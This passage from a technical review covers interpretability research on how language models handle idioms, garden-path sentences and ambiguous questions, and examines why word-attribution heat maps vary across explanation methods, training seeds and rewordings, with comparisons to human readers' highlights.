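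Oh and colleagues also ran the test in the other direction, copying the activity of the early MLPs and 20 attention heads from the idiom sentence into the run on "He would kick the container because he was so". On average, F rose by 0.17 and L fell by 0.29, while patching randomly chosen parts changed each score by less than 0.01. The effects varied widely between idioms, with standard deviations of 0.49 for F and 0.58 for L, much larger than the averages.

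Gomes (2025), in *Anatomy of an Idiom*, used a different model and measure and also found that idioms are processed in the early layers. Gomes studied eight idioms in Gemma 2-2B, comparing, for example, the activity at the last tokens of "That was a piece of cake" and "That was easy". By layer 4 their similarity was about 0.6, where 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. Similarity for near copies such as "That was a slice of cake" stayed below about 0.45. Gomes then patched individual connections between heads and layers. Attention between the idiom's words mattered mainly in layers 0 to 2, and the figurative meaning emerged in layers 3 to 5, almost always at the idiom's last word.

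One head in layer 2 contributed to six of the eight idioms, but Gomes found a separate pattern in it for each idiom and no general "idiom" signal. The head matched "kicked" strongly with "bucket" and "missed" with "boat", while mixed pairs such as "kicked" and "sack" matched far less. Gomes chose a cut-off for which connections to keep, and acknowledges that this choice was partly subjective.

The literal reading survives this early processing. Oh and colleagues followed both readings to the end of the sentence and found two competing routes. The first runs through "because", the token right after the idiom. After layer 4, the activity there resembles the figurative paraphrase more than the literal one. Replacing that activity with activity from the literal paraphrase lowered F by up to 0.10 and raised L by up to 0.13.

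To isolate the second, direct route, the researchers replaced the activity at the idiom's tokens with activity from a paraphrase, then restored the original activity at "because". Any change in the output must therefore have bypassed "because". Inserting the figurative paraphrase cut L by up to 0.25 and raised F by up to 0.20. Inserting the literal paraphrase lowered F and raised L by at most 0.10 each. This suggests that the direct route carries mostly the literal reading, and that both readings influence the final prediction.

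An earlier sentence can settle an idiom's meaning for a human reader, but in the model it mainly shifts the balance between the two readings. Oh and colleagues put sentences such as "His breath rattled after every step" or "The vending machine ate his coins" before the idiom. They kept only the cases in which the context moved the scores in the right direction, so their results describe successful disambiguation. After a figurative context, knocking out early MLPs lowered F by up to 0.62. After a literal context, knocking out the MLP in layer 1 still lowered F by up to 0.33, so the network was retrieving the figurative reading even when the context favored the literal one. Attention in layers 3 to 7 then helped correct this, since knocking it out raised F and lowered L.

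Oh and colleagues found the same broad pattern in three other models, all small compared with current commercial systems. The largest has about 8 billion learned numbers. *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (2026) tested larger models by asking them what an idiom means without giving them any context. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro leaned strongly towards the figurative meaning. Gemini, which leaned furthest, was right about only 51% of literal uses, compared with 64% for Mixtral, an older model that hardly leaned either way. These results would fit an early, automatic retrieval of the figurative meaning, but behaviour alone can't show that the larger models use the same layers or routes as the smaller ones.

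The two-way scoring is also a simplification. "Break the ice" can mean to start a conversation or to ease tension, and Oh and colleagues' method treats these as one figurative reading.

### Garden-path sentences

Idioms are ambiguous in what their words mean together, while a garden-path sentence is temporarily ambiguous in its grammar. In "The girl fed the lamb was upset because she asked for beef", most readers first take the girl to be feeding the lamb. At "was" they have to switch to the reading in which someone fed lamb to the girl. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) cites an experiment in which readers took over 300 milliseconds longer on "was" and the next two words than when the sentence began "The girl who was fed the lamb".

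Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, studied what happens inside Pythia-70m, a very small model, and Gemma-2-2b before a sentence's meaning is settled. One fragment was "After the politician signed the bill". If the next token is a comma, the politician signed the bill. If it is "was", "the bill" begins a new clause, as in "After the politician signed, the bill was sent to the printer". Another fragment, "The guitarist knew the song", can continue with a full stop or with "was". They used 24 fragments of each type.

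They used sparse autoencoders to break the activity into features, and estimated how much switching off each feature would change the difference in probability between the two continuations. In Pythia, they found 65 influential features for the politician type and 155 for the guitarist type. They labelled the features by hand, using texts that strongly activated each one.

The features reflected both grammar and shallow cues. In the upper layers, some responded to subjects, objects or the ends of clauses, which distinguish the two readings. Most of the influential features were in the lower layers and responded to a single word. One fired only on "the" and affected the prediction, even though that word doesn't favor either reading. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), which reviews 140 studies of grammar inside language models, also notes that the few mixed and critical findings point to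 heavy reliance on surface patterns.

Hanna and Mueller checked that the grammatical features mattered by changing them. When they raised the subject features, switched off the object features and adjusted the end-of-clause features, Pythia's preference for the comma reversed. Changing the same number of random features did nothing. The result held on a larger set of nearly 8,000 sentences of each type.

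The selected features still left out much of what the models were doing. Hanna and Mueller measured how much of the preference the selected features reproduce when the rest are switched off, on a scale where 1 is a full match. Pythia scored 0.20 for the guitarist type and 3.48 for the politician type, probably because the selection missed important features that reduce the preference. Gemma scored 0.07 and 0.23. Getting close to 1 took many hundreds of features in Pythia and thousands in Gemma, too many to label by hand.

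On the ambiguous fragments, features for both readings were active at once. More than half of the features for each reading were active, with average strengths between 0.27 and 0.41, even though most features are off most of the time. Hanna and Mueller then trained a probe, a separate classifier that predicts the grammatical relation between two words from the model's activity. It gave both readings a substantial probability in every layer but the last. The probe is weaker evidence than the feature activations, because it also gave some probability to the impossible reading when the sentence was unambiguous.

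A model's output alone would be a poor guide to how many readings are active. Models react much less than people when a garden-path sentence resolves. Timkey and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-2's predictions account for a slowdown of about 8 milliseconds, nearly 40 times less than the slowdown in people. They tested whether the gap arises because models keep more readings open than people do, using a type of network that builds explicit sentence structures as it predicts words. They limited it to between 1 and 1,000 structures at a time. With fewer structures the predicted slowdown grew, but it stayed far below the human one, even when they removed every structure compatible with the correct reading. So a mild reaction at "was" doesn't show that a model had kept the second reading open.

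Hanna and Mueller also asked Gemma questions about finished sentences, such as "Did the boy feed the chicken?" after "The boy fed the chicken smiled", where the correct answer is no. Gemma answered 83.3% of these questions correctly for the guitarist type and 70.9% for the politician type. The features it used to answer barely overlapped with those that had shaped its next-word predictions (0% for one type and 0.2% for the other). The features that mattered most for the answers favoured "Yes" or "No" in general, and some of them typically fired on phrases such as "Certainly" and "Of course". A model's answer about what a sentence meant is therefore weak evidence of how it processed the sentence at the time.

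The choice of tool also affects what researchers see. A standard sparse autoencoder treats each token's activity as independent of the tokens before it. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, showed that this assumption is wrong, since the preceding 500 tokens can predict up to 80% of the variation in a token's activity. They built an alternative that splits the activity into a part predictable from earlier context and a part that is new at the current token.

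Lubana and colleagues compared the context component with standard sparse autoencoders on 50 garden-path sentences and 50 controls, using Gemma-2-2B. One pair was "The old man the boat", in which old people operate a boat, and "The sailors man the boat". They measured how similar the subject, verb and object were in each tool's output. These similarities differed strongly between the ambiguous sentences and the controls with standard sparse autoencoders, but barely changed with the context component. When they grouped the words by similarity, the context component linked "man" to "the boat", as the correct reading requires, while the standard tool followed the misleading reading.

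A component that barely changes might also not represent the ambiguity. The groupings are evidence against this, but they are illustrations from individual sentences. Still, the result calls for caution about Hanna and Mueller's features, which came from standard sparse autoencoders. Some of the apparent competition between readings may come from analysing each token separately.

### Ambiguous questions

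Hanna and Mueller distinguish between representing two readings of a text and recognising that the text is ambiguous. Their study provides evidence only of the first. A chatbot needs the second to ask for clarification when a user's message is ambiguous.

Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, looked for such a signal in three open-weight models. They used pairs of questions such as "Who won MVP at the All-Star game 2018?" and "Who won MVP at the NBA All-Star game in 2018?" They averaged the activity in one layer over all the tokens of a question, before the model began its answer, and trained a simple classifier on the result. The classifier told unclear questions from clear ones with 91% to 97% accuracy, and it relied on very few neurons. Its accuracy fell sharply when they added random noise to the most heavily weighted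 neurons, one in Mistral 7B, one in Gemma 7B and three in Llama 3.1 8B. In each model, the same neurons stood out on both datasets.

Zhang and colleagues then changed these neurons while the models processed 500 unclear questions from each dataset that the models would normally answer directly. Another model judged whether the new responses asked for clarification or declined to answer. The researchers also ran the reverse experiment on questions that the models had originally declined.

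| Model | Neurons changed | Declined or asked for clarification | Same, after changing all neurons | Answered directly after the reverse change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 50–52% | 63–93% | 53–56% |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 18–24% | 69–74% | 20–23% |
| Gemma 7B | 1 | 12–13% | 54–57% | 17–18% |

Each range covers the two datasets, and the starting rate was always 0%. These are large effects for so few neurons, especially in Llama. But Zhang and colleagues compared them only with the effects of changing the top 50, the top 100 and all neurons, not randomly chosen ones, so it is harder to tell how special these neurons are.

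It is also unclear whether the neurons represent ambiguity. Each clear question is an unclear one with detail added, so it is usually longer and more specific. Averaging a neuron's values over tokens can make a difference in length look like a difference in ambiguity. Suppose a neuron has a value of 300 at the first token and about zero everywhere else, as some neurons in language models roughly do. Its average is 30 for a question of 10 tokens and 20 for one of 15, so it would separate short questions from long ones even if it carried no information about their meaning. The experiments show that the neurons affect whether the model answers, but they don't rule out this explanation of why the neurons predict ambiguity.

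*FinInteract* (2026) found that a simple classifier could identify the kind of ambiguity in a financial question from the activity of two larger open models. It was 80% accurate, compared with 60% for always guessing the more common kind. The paper says it still lacks some controls, including for the words used. *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts* (2026) found that activity in the MLPs becomes more spread out as a text becomes more ambiguous or leaves more unspecified.

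If models do have a signal of ambiguity, they often fail to act on it. The models in *FinInteract* still tended to pick an interpretation and answer without asking. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) similarly found that models recognised ambiguous questions when asked to judge them but rarely asked for clarification when asked to answer them.

A heat map doesn't help the user here. If a model answers the All-Star question with a basketball player, the map might highlight "MVP", "All-Star" and "2018". But the answer depended on the assumption that the question was about basketball and not baseball, and the map can't score that assumption because no token in the text represents it.

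### One total for several readings

When the readings do depend on words in the text, a heat map still reports only their combined effect. Timkey and colleagues give the rule for combining the readings of an unfinished sentence:

P(next word) = Σ P(reading) × P(next word given that reading)

An ordinary language model doesn't have to calculate this sum explicitly, but the sum shows why the output probabilities don't reveal how the model weights each reading. For example, suppose that "was" can't follow "After the politician signed the bill" on the reading where the politician signed the bill. One imaginary model gives the other reading a weight of 0.1 and, under that reading, gives "was" a probability of 0.5. A second gives that reading a weight of 0.5 and, under it, gives "was" a probability of 0.1. Both models give "was" an overall probability of 0.05, although the first strongly favors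 one reading and the second weights them equally.

A deletion method would divide the same total among the words in both cases. If the two models also gave the same probability on every shortened version of the text, their word scores and interaction scores would be identical.

In Oh and colleagues' experiments, the idiom "kick the bucket" supported figurative continuations through the word "because" but held them back through the direct route. Deleting "bucket" removes both effects at once, so they can cancel in the word's score, as they did for "sick" in the music example.

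Contrasting the comma with "was" would help with the politician sentence, but not every ambiguity has such a pair of words. Hanna and Mueller used a third type of sentence, such as "The woman brought the mail". When the wording allowed only the less obvious reading, Pythia gave little probability to either the full stop or "was". The most likely next word was "to", which fits both readings, and Hanna and Mueller dropped this type from the rest of their analysis.

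Knockouts and patching can separate the routes, but so far researchers have mostly used them on short English sentences built to have two known readings, in models much smaller than the leading ones. A real message may have readings that nobody has listed, so researchers would have no paraphrase of those readings to patch in.

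## Why the same prediction gets different explanations

Users usually see heat maps rather than patching experiments, and two heat maps of the same prediction may highlight different words. Word scores depend on the attribution method, the model and the text, as Müller, Toborek and colleagues set out in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023). Researchers can vary one of these while holding the other two fixed, by applying another method to the same model, training the model again from a different random start, or rewording the text while trying to preserve its meaning.

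The experiments that measure these changes did not compare ambiguous texts with matched clear ones. What they imply for ambiguity is therefore mostly inference.

### A different method

Researchers at first treated agreement between explanation methods as a sign of quality. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) traces this practice to Jain and Wallace, who compared attention weights with simpler scores for text classifiers. It questions the practice by comparing five attribution methods on two types of language model. Two methods can agree and both be wrong, and a method that disagrees with a poor one may be better.

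By then the disagreement was well documented. Krishna and colleagues had compared explanations of tabular data, text and images and called the result the "disagreement problem". Sarpong and Commey report that the median rank correlation in that study was below 0.5, where 1 means two methods rank the inputs identically and 0 means their rankings are unrelated. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) compared six methods on a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. It pointed out that the results of such comparisons depend on how many top tokens the researcher counts, and that there was no settled way to choose the number.

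Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, removed all meaning from the task to see what explanation methods would highlight. They generated 20-token texts by drawing at random from a small set of tokens, such as full stops and commas, and gave each text a random label. They then fine-tuned (further trained) BERT and ModernBERT, a newer model of the same type, on 8,000 of these texts. Nothing in the texts predicted the labels, so the models performed at chance level on new texts.

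A method with no preferences should give its highest score about equally often to each of the 20 positions and each kind of token. Kamp and colleagues trained each model with ten random seeds, which fix the random choices made during training. They then applied six methods and recorded the top token in each of 1,000 test texts. The table shows how far the top tokens were from an even spread in the texts of full stops and commas, from 0 (no preference) to 1 (the maximum).

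| Method | BERT, position | ModernBERT, position | BERT, token | ModernBERT, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition SHAP | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| LIME | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Plain gradient | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Gradient times input | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Integrated Gradients without the final multiplication by the input | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Integrated Gradients with it | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

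With ModernBERT, plain gradients strongly favoured the start of the text. Integrated Gradients selected tokens more evenly across the text but favoured full stops over commas. ModernBERT is newer than BERT but did not remove these preferences. Across three artificial datasets, the preference for certain positions was weaker with ModernBERT in 13 of 18 comparisons, but the preference for certain tokens was weaker with BERT in 15 of 18.

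At least part of these preferences must come from the methods, because all six explained the same trained models. In all six combinations of model and dataset, the method whose choice of positions differed most from the others was also the one furthest from an even spread across positions. The same was true for kinds of token in four of the six. Kamp and colleagues cautiously suggest that an explanation unlike the others is more likely to be unreliable. But if five methods are close to an even spread and the sixth isn't, the sixth will also differ most from the others, so the two findings are hardly independent. The output of a model trained on random labels may also depend slightly on the first token, in which case a gradient that highlights this token is correct.

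The standard faithfulness tests, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, couldn't identify the most biased method. Both scores were close to zero for all six methods because deleting tokens barely changes the output of a model that has learned nothing.

Kamp and colleagues then used a real task, detecting whether a text describes causes and effects. Each text contained three sentences, either all causal or all non-causal, and the dataset included them in every order. BERT and ModernBERT both solved the task almost perfectly. BERT's explanations leaned slightly towards the last sentence, especially in non-causal texts. LIME mostly picked causal verbs such as "produce" and "weaken" for BERT, while Integrated Gradients also picked punctuation, words like "the" and topic words such as "climate" for ModernBERT.

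An ambiguous sentence probably falls somewhere between these tasks. It contains evidence that may not clearly favour one reading, so a method's biases could determine which word stands out. The experiment doesn't test this, because random punctuation has no readings.

Sarpong and Commey argue that not every disagreement between explanation methods is a failure. Plain gradients and SHAP measure different quantities, so they shouldn't be expected to always match. Before calling two methods inconsistent, a researcher should check that both explain the same output, score the same units, treat absent words alike and use the same baseline, and that neither result is a poor approximation. Only a disagreement that remains after these checks is substantive.

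The music example shows that this matters for context-dependent words. In "That beat is sick", simple deletion gave "sick" a score of 0.6 and Shapley averaging gave it 0. Both scores are correct for the imaginary model. For two words, the difference between the methods has a simple form:

deletion score − Shapley score = ½ × interaction

The interaction was 1.2, so each word's two scores differ by 0.6. When the words contribute independently, the interaction is zero and the methods agree exactly. They disagree when one word changes what the other contributes, as happens when context settles a word's sense. Disagreement between them may therefore be a useful warning that a word's effect depends on its neighbours. It doesn't show that a word is ambiguous, because two synonyms that make each other redundant also interact.

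A single method can also give different scores for the same prediction. SHAP and LIME do this because they sample at random. Müller and colleagues measured the effect by computing the scores ten times for the same text and model. They used 20 classifiers that sort news articles by topic, with an average text length of 43 words. They counted scores as settled once moving to the next larger sample size no longer halved the variation. SHAP's scores had settled for none of the 20 models at 100 samples per text and for all of them at 150. The software they used defaulted to 25 samples for SHAP and 50 for LIME. Running the model on more samples is a simple remedy for this instability.

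### The limits of scores that add up

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on what some attribution scores can reveal, even when they are computed exactly. The limit applies to methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus the average output under the baseline. It is linear if, for a model that adds up a separate function of each input, every input gets the score that its own function would give it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

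Two imaginary models each take a single number as input, with a baseline of 0 and an actual input of 1. The first model's output always equals its input. The second model's output rises from 0 to 1.5 as the input goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls to 1 as the input reaches 1. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual input, so a complete method must give the input a score of 1 in both cases. Yet raising the input slightly above 1 would increase the first model's output and lower the second's, a difference that the plain gradient captures (+1 for the first model, −1 for the second).

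The general result covers any two ways in which a model might behave near the input. If the set of possible models is rich enough, as it is for ordinary neural networks, there is always a pair of models that behave in these two ways and get the same score. Suppose that someone uses the scores alone to decide between the two behaviours. Sensitivity is the rate at which they detect the second behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the rate at which they correctly rule it out when the first is present. Both rates refer to the worst case over all the possible models. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

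specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin instead of using the scores gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5 each, which reaches this limit. Without further assumptions about the model, no rule based on the scores can guarantee a better result.

A worst case could be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten neural networks on each of eight tabular and image datasets. They tested whether explanation methods could identify which direction of change in an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing on either question. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images.

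Later papers sometimes cite the theorem for more than it proves. Sarpong and Commey say it shows that disagreement between methods is unavoidable, but two methods can agree perfectly and still fail to reveal how the model behaves. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, say it shows that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

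The experiments did not include text, and the proof requires inputs that can take more than a few values. A word that is either present or deleted has only two values, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to deletion scores. But the two-word examples showed a similar problem, since models that treat a pair of words quite differently can have the same scores.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly on changed inputs. For ambiguous text, this suggests testing whether the model reads "sick" as praise by replacing "beat" with "child" and comparing the outputs. This test answers a narrower question than a heat map appears to, but its result doesn't depend on how an explanation method divides credit among words.

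### A different training run

Researchers can separate the effects of training from those of the explanation method by applying the same method to several models. Random seeds control, among other things, the order of the training texts and the starting values of some of the network's parameters. Two models trained on the same data with different seeds can be equally accurate and still use different evidence. Statisticians call the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

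*On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) was an early study of how the random seed affects attention, gradient and LIME explanations. Müller and colleagues later removed every source of randomness from training except the network's starting values. Their 20 news classifiers averaged 91% accuracy and gave nearly identical output probabilities. For each pair of models, they compared explanations only on texts that both models labeled the same way. Across the news data and three tabular datasets, the explanations usually differed greatly. In *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025), speech models from separate training runs agreed on the vast majority of recordings, but their attributions generally agreed little.

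To compare explanations fairly, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024), in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, use models whose accuracy does not differ significantly, which they call equivalent, so accuracy is no reason to prefer one over another. They compare explanations only on texts for which the models predict the same label. They trained classifiers based on CamemBERT, a French model, to separate news reports from opinion pieces published by a Belgian broadcaster, and found that explanations varied between equivalent models.

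Different explanations of the same prediction can all be true, because two models can reach the same answer in different ways. But if all possible explanations were equally common among equivalent models, choosing one would be arbitrary. Bogaert and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the distribution of explanations. They also trained a simpler classifier on hand-designed features of the text, and its explanations were the same every time. It was slightly less accurate, but adding features derived from CamemBERT's explanations closed part of the gap.

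Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, measured the variation with a score called the Mean Correlation With Mean Explanation. For a text of n words and m equivalent models, each model supplies a list of n word scores. The calculation sets one model aside, averages the lists of the others, and computes the correlation between the omitted list and that average. It does this for every model in turn and averages the results:

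MCWME = (1/m) × Σᵢ correlation(eᵢ, average of all eⱼ with j ≠ i)

where eᵢ is the list of word scores from model i. The correlation is Pearson's, which is 1 when two lists rise and fall together exactly, about 0 when they are unrelated, and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls.

Suppose that three models explain a three-word text by scoring each word. Two produce the scores (1, 0, 0) and the third produces (0, 1, 0). Each model's scores are compared with the average of the other two. For each of the first two models, that average is (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the correlation is 0.5. For the third, the average is (1, 0, 0) and the correlation is −0.5. The final score is the mean of the three correlations, (0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5) / 3, or about 0.17.

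Loncour and colleagues fine-tuned 200 models per task, changing only the random seed, and explained their predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method always gives the same result for the same model and text, so any variation must come from training. In the first task, each of 10,000 ten-word sentences contained either "John" or "James", and the name alone determined the label. They compared 100 equivalent models on 80 texts that the models all labelled the same way. The explanations were almost perfectly stable and put nearly all the relevance on the name.

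Shuffling the words in the sentences, in both training and testing, made the explanations slightly less stable in all but one comparison, although the name still determined the label. Loncour and colleagues suspect that the models pick up small, irrelevant relations between words, which then appear in the attributions.

In the next task, sentences either contained "John" or had a random word in its place. The models could still label every text correctly, but one label now depended on "John" being absent. For texts with that label, the stability score fell to about 0.7.

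Attribution methods that score the words of a text cannot highlight a missing word. If a model only checks for "John", deleting any word from "Today went to the market" leaves the label unchanged because "John" is still absent, so an exact deletion method would score every word at zero. Layer-wise relevance propagation usually has to share the output score among the words that are present. In Loncour and colleagues' example, the relevance was spread more evenly and tended to be highest at the start and end of the sentence and around the replaced word.

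The score of 0.7 is surprisingly high, because random explanations would score about 0. Loncour and colleagues suggest that the models treat some irrelevant words as more relevant than others. The preference for certain positions resembles the one found with random labels, so part of the 0.7 may reflect a shared position preference rather than a shared reason for the prediction. Similarly, Kamp and colleagues found that in texts without causal language, the methods picked more punctuation and function words in place of the missing signal.

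A stability score near 0.7 can also occur when models split completely over which word mattered. Suppose that, for a ten-word text, 50 of 100 models put all their relevance on one word and the other 50 put all of theirs on another. Each model's correlation with the average of the rest is about 0.66, so the stability score is too. Loncour and colleagues' example didn't show such a split, but a split can't be distinguished from general agreement with some noise by the score alone. The difference would be important if two readings of an ambiguous text depended on different words. Plotting each word's scores across models, as both Loncour and colleagues and Bogaert and colleagues did, can reveal a split.

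Loncour and colleagues' last comparison used real texts. The models separated abstracts of astrophysics papers from abstracts in number theory with 99.8% accuracy, and French news from opinion with about 96% accuracy. Explanations were less stable on the news and opinion task. Loncour and colleagues suggest that the abstracts have more distinctive vocabulary, while telling news from opinion requires more attention to how words relate to each other.

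If that is right, explanations should be less stable for irony and other texts whose meaning depends on combinations of words. But the French articles were also more than twice as long, and the models for them were trained on a different language, so it is unclear from the experiment which difference mattered. The results for absent words give a firmer reason for concern about cultural context, because a shared norm that the text doesn't mention can't receive a score either. Whether such norms would make explanations less stable is still untested.

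### Choosing between one model and many

Averaging the explanations of equivalent models would produce a more stable heat map, but it would no longer describe any one model. Caraker and colleagues turned this trade-off into a theorem about rankings of features. They define three properties:

- A ranking is faithful if it puts one feature above another whenever the model gives the first a higher score.
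- It is stable if the same ranking applies to every model that training could have produced.
- It is complete if it decides the order of every pair, with no ties. This is unrelated to completeness in Bilodeau and colleagues' sense.

Suppose one model scores feature A above feature B and an equally good model scores B above A. A complete ranking must put one feature above the other, and a stable ranking must use the same order for both models. Either order is unfaithful to one of the models, so no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful.

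The problem arises only if equally good models rank features in different orders. Caraker and colleagues argue that this is expected when features are strongly correlated, because a model can use either one. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Their theorem concerns a feature's importance over a whole dataset, not a word's score in a single text. But the proof uses only the order of two scores, so it should also apply when two models rank a pair of words in one text in opposite orders. Words that often occur together, such as "Posting" and "Host" in newsgroup headers, are likely candidates for such disagreement.

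Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the scores of many models and reporting a tie when features are interchangeable. They estimate that with at least 25 models, rankings flip less than 1% of the time. The average helps show what models trained this way tend to rely on, but someone who wants to know why a deployed system flagged their message needs an explanation of that particular model. If half the models rely on one word and half on another, the average gives both words equal credit, although no model used them equally.

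### A different wording

Researchers usually test how rewording affects an explanation by changing a text slightly and checking whether the top-scoring word changes. In *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this for six models on short and long film reviews and news articles. They scored each word by deleting it. They then introduced typing errors, replaced words with synonyms, deleted or shuffled words, or translated the text into German and back. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the top-scoring word changed.

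Zhang and colleagues also calculated the flip rate for only the cases where the predicted label stayed the same, so that both explanations concerned the same output.

| Model | Flip rate, all cases | Flip rate, same label |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 47.5% | 47.1% |
| RoBERTa | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion numbers | 14.7% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 15.0% | 13.3% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 11.9% | 10.5% |
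| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 8.3% | 7.5% |

Most of the instability remained when the label stayed the same. The models that generate text had much lower flip rates than BERT and RoBERTa, which read a whole text at once. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't separate the effect of design from that of size, because the text-generating models were also far larger.

The averages combine very different edits. Deleting words changed the top word in 83% of cases for BERT and RoBERTa and 20% for the larger models. Shuffling changed it in 69% and 22% of cases, respectively. Synonyms and back-translation, which are meant to preserve meaning, changed it in only 2% to 3% of cases for both groups, which suggests that explanations are fairly stable under this kind of rewording.

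Part of the effect of deletion and shuffling may come from how Zhang and colleagues count flips. Their formula compares the position of the top word, not the word itself. If "gorgeous" is the fourth word and an edit removes the first, "gorgeous" becomes the third, and the formula counts a flip although the same word still ranks highest. Back-translation can return a sentence almost unchanged, so its low flip rates are only reassuring if the translation changed the wording.

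The results for the smaller models need another check. RoBERTa almost always kept its label on all three datasets, even though some edits removed up to a fifth of the words. It could be robust, but a classifier that gives nearly every text the same label would also rarely change its label. Knowing each model's accuracy on these tasks would help distinguish the two possibilities.

The flip rate also depends on the method. In a smaller test with BERT on short film reviews, the top word changed in 74% of cases with LIME and 59% with simple deletion. Rewording tests therefore also measure how sensitive the method itself is, including any randomness in its sampling.

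In *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*, Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that synonyms had a larger effect. They computed SHAP scores for film reviews and replaced about 20% of the words with synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups words by sense. Their stability score for BERT fell by 10% to 14%. On the test set of short reviews, it fell from 0.110 to 0.095, a statistically significant drop.

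But the score compares pairs of different reviews with the same label, not a review with its own reworded version. It measures how similar the two reviews' lists of word scores are using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists have the same pattern, then does the same for the reworded reviews. There is little reason to expect the third word of one positive review to score like the third word of another, so values near 0.1 are unsurprising.

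The score can also miss a complete change. Suppose the explanations of two reviews both give all the credit to the first word, and after rewording both give it all to the second. The similarity between the explanations is 1 before and after, even though both have changed entirely. The drop that Sakib and colleagues found shows that explanations of same-label texts became less alike, but it doesn't measure how much any individual explanation changed.

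Sampling may also have added noise. Sakib and colleagues limited SHAP to 100 runs of the model per text. In Müller and colleagues' tests, SHAP scores had not settled at 100 samples for any model, even on news texts of about 43 words, and the long film reviews contain many more words. The test is worth repeating with more runs, but the two studies used different models and software, so Müller and colleagues' result doesn't prove that the drop is noise.

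Synonym tests are especially hard to interpret for ambiguous words. Replacing "bat" in "she picked up the bat" with a word that means only the animal or only the sports equipment removes the ambiguity. This changes the meaning, so a faithful explanation may need to change too. The label can stay the same even when the model's reading changes, as with the two "bank" sentences that a model may both label positive, so a test that rewords ambiguous text has to check both the label and the reading.

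## How far people agree on their reasons

A stability score for a set of equivalent models is hard to judge without a human benchmark. If readers who choose the same label point to different words as their reasons, we should not expect models to agree perfectly on theirs. *Explanation Variability in Text Classification* (Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues, 2026) compares readers and models directly on short French texts.

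### Forty-two readers and a hundred models

Twenty-six master's students of journalism sorted 60 excerpts from Belgian news outlets into news and opinion, and all 26 agreed on only 16. Bogaert and colleagues drew ten of those 16 at random, five news and five opinion, and gave them to 16 more readers from a variety of occupations. Each reader highlighted the words that influenced each decision in yellow (slightly important), orange (important) or red (very important). All the readers were native French speakers.

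The students therefore found the label of each of the ten texts clear, but six people called one of the news texts opinion. All six must have been among the 16 later readers, so training in journalism may affect how people distinguish news from opinion.

Bogaert and colleagues fine-tuned CamemBERT 100 times on 8,000 articles, changing only the random seed, and explained the predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation. This method gives each word a value between 0 and 1, while the readers had only four options. To compare the two, the researchers scored the readers' colours as 0.33, 0.66 and 1, with 0 for no highlight. They also rounded the models' values in two ways. Linear rounding cuts the scale at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Human-aligned rounding assigns each colour to as many words as the readers did in that text.

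They measured agreement within each group with the same stability score that Loncour and colleagues used, the Mean Correlation With Mean Explanation. They calculated it once with all the word scores and once with only the top word's score, setting the others to zero. Readers often marked several words in red, so each red word was treated in turn as the top one.

The readers agreed with one another on the top word more than the models did, but across all words the models tended to agree more. The readers highlighted a few long passages and left most of the text blank, while the models spread small scores over many words. Much of the models' agreement was therefore on words of little importance.

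Readers agreed slightly more about opinion pieces than about news, perhaps because opinion pieces contain obvious signs of a writer's attitude. Agreement between models was higher for news, at least when all words counted. The models' agreement score levelled off between 0.6 and 0.8 for news, once each explanation included about 60 words, and between 0.4 and 0.5 for opinion, at about 20 words.

Linear rounding raised the models' agreement on the top word and lowered their agreement on all words, which brought both scores closer to the readers'. Human-aligned rounding brought them closer still. But rounding can raise the top-word score without any change in what the models do. Suppose one model scores three words 0.95, 0.85 and 0.10, and another scores them 0.85, 0.95 and 0.10. Their top words differ, so the correlation between their top-word lists is −0.5. Linear rounding turns the first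 two words red in both lists. Each of those words then counts as the top word in turn, and the correlation rises to 0.5.

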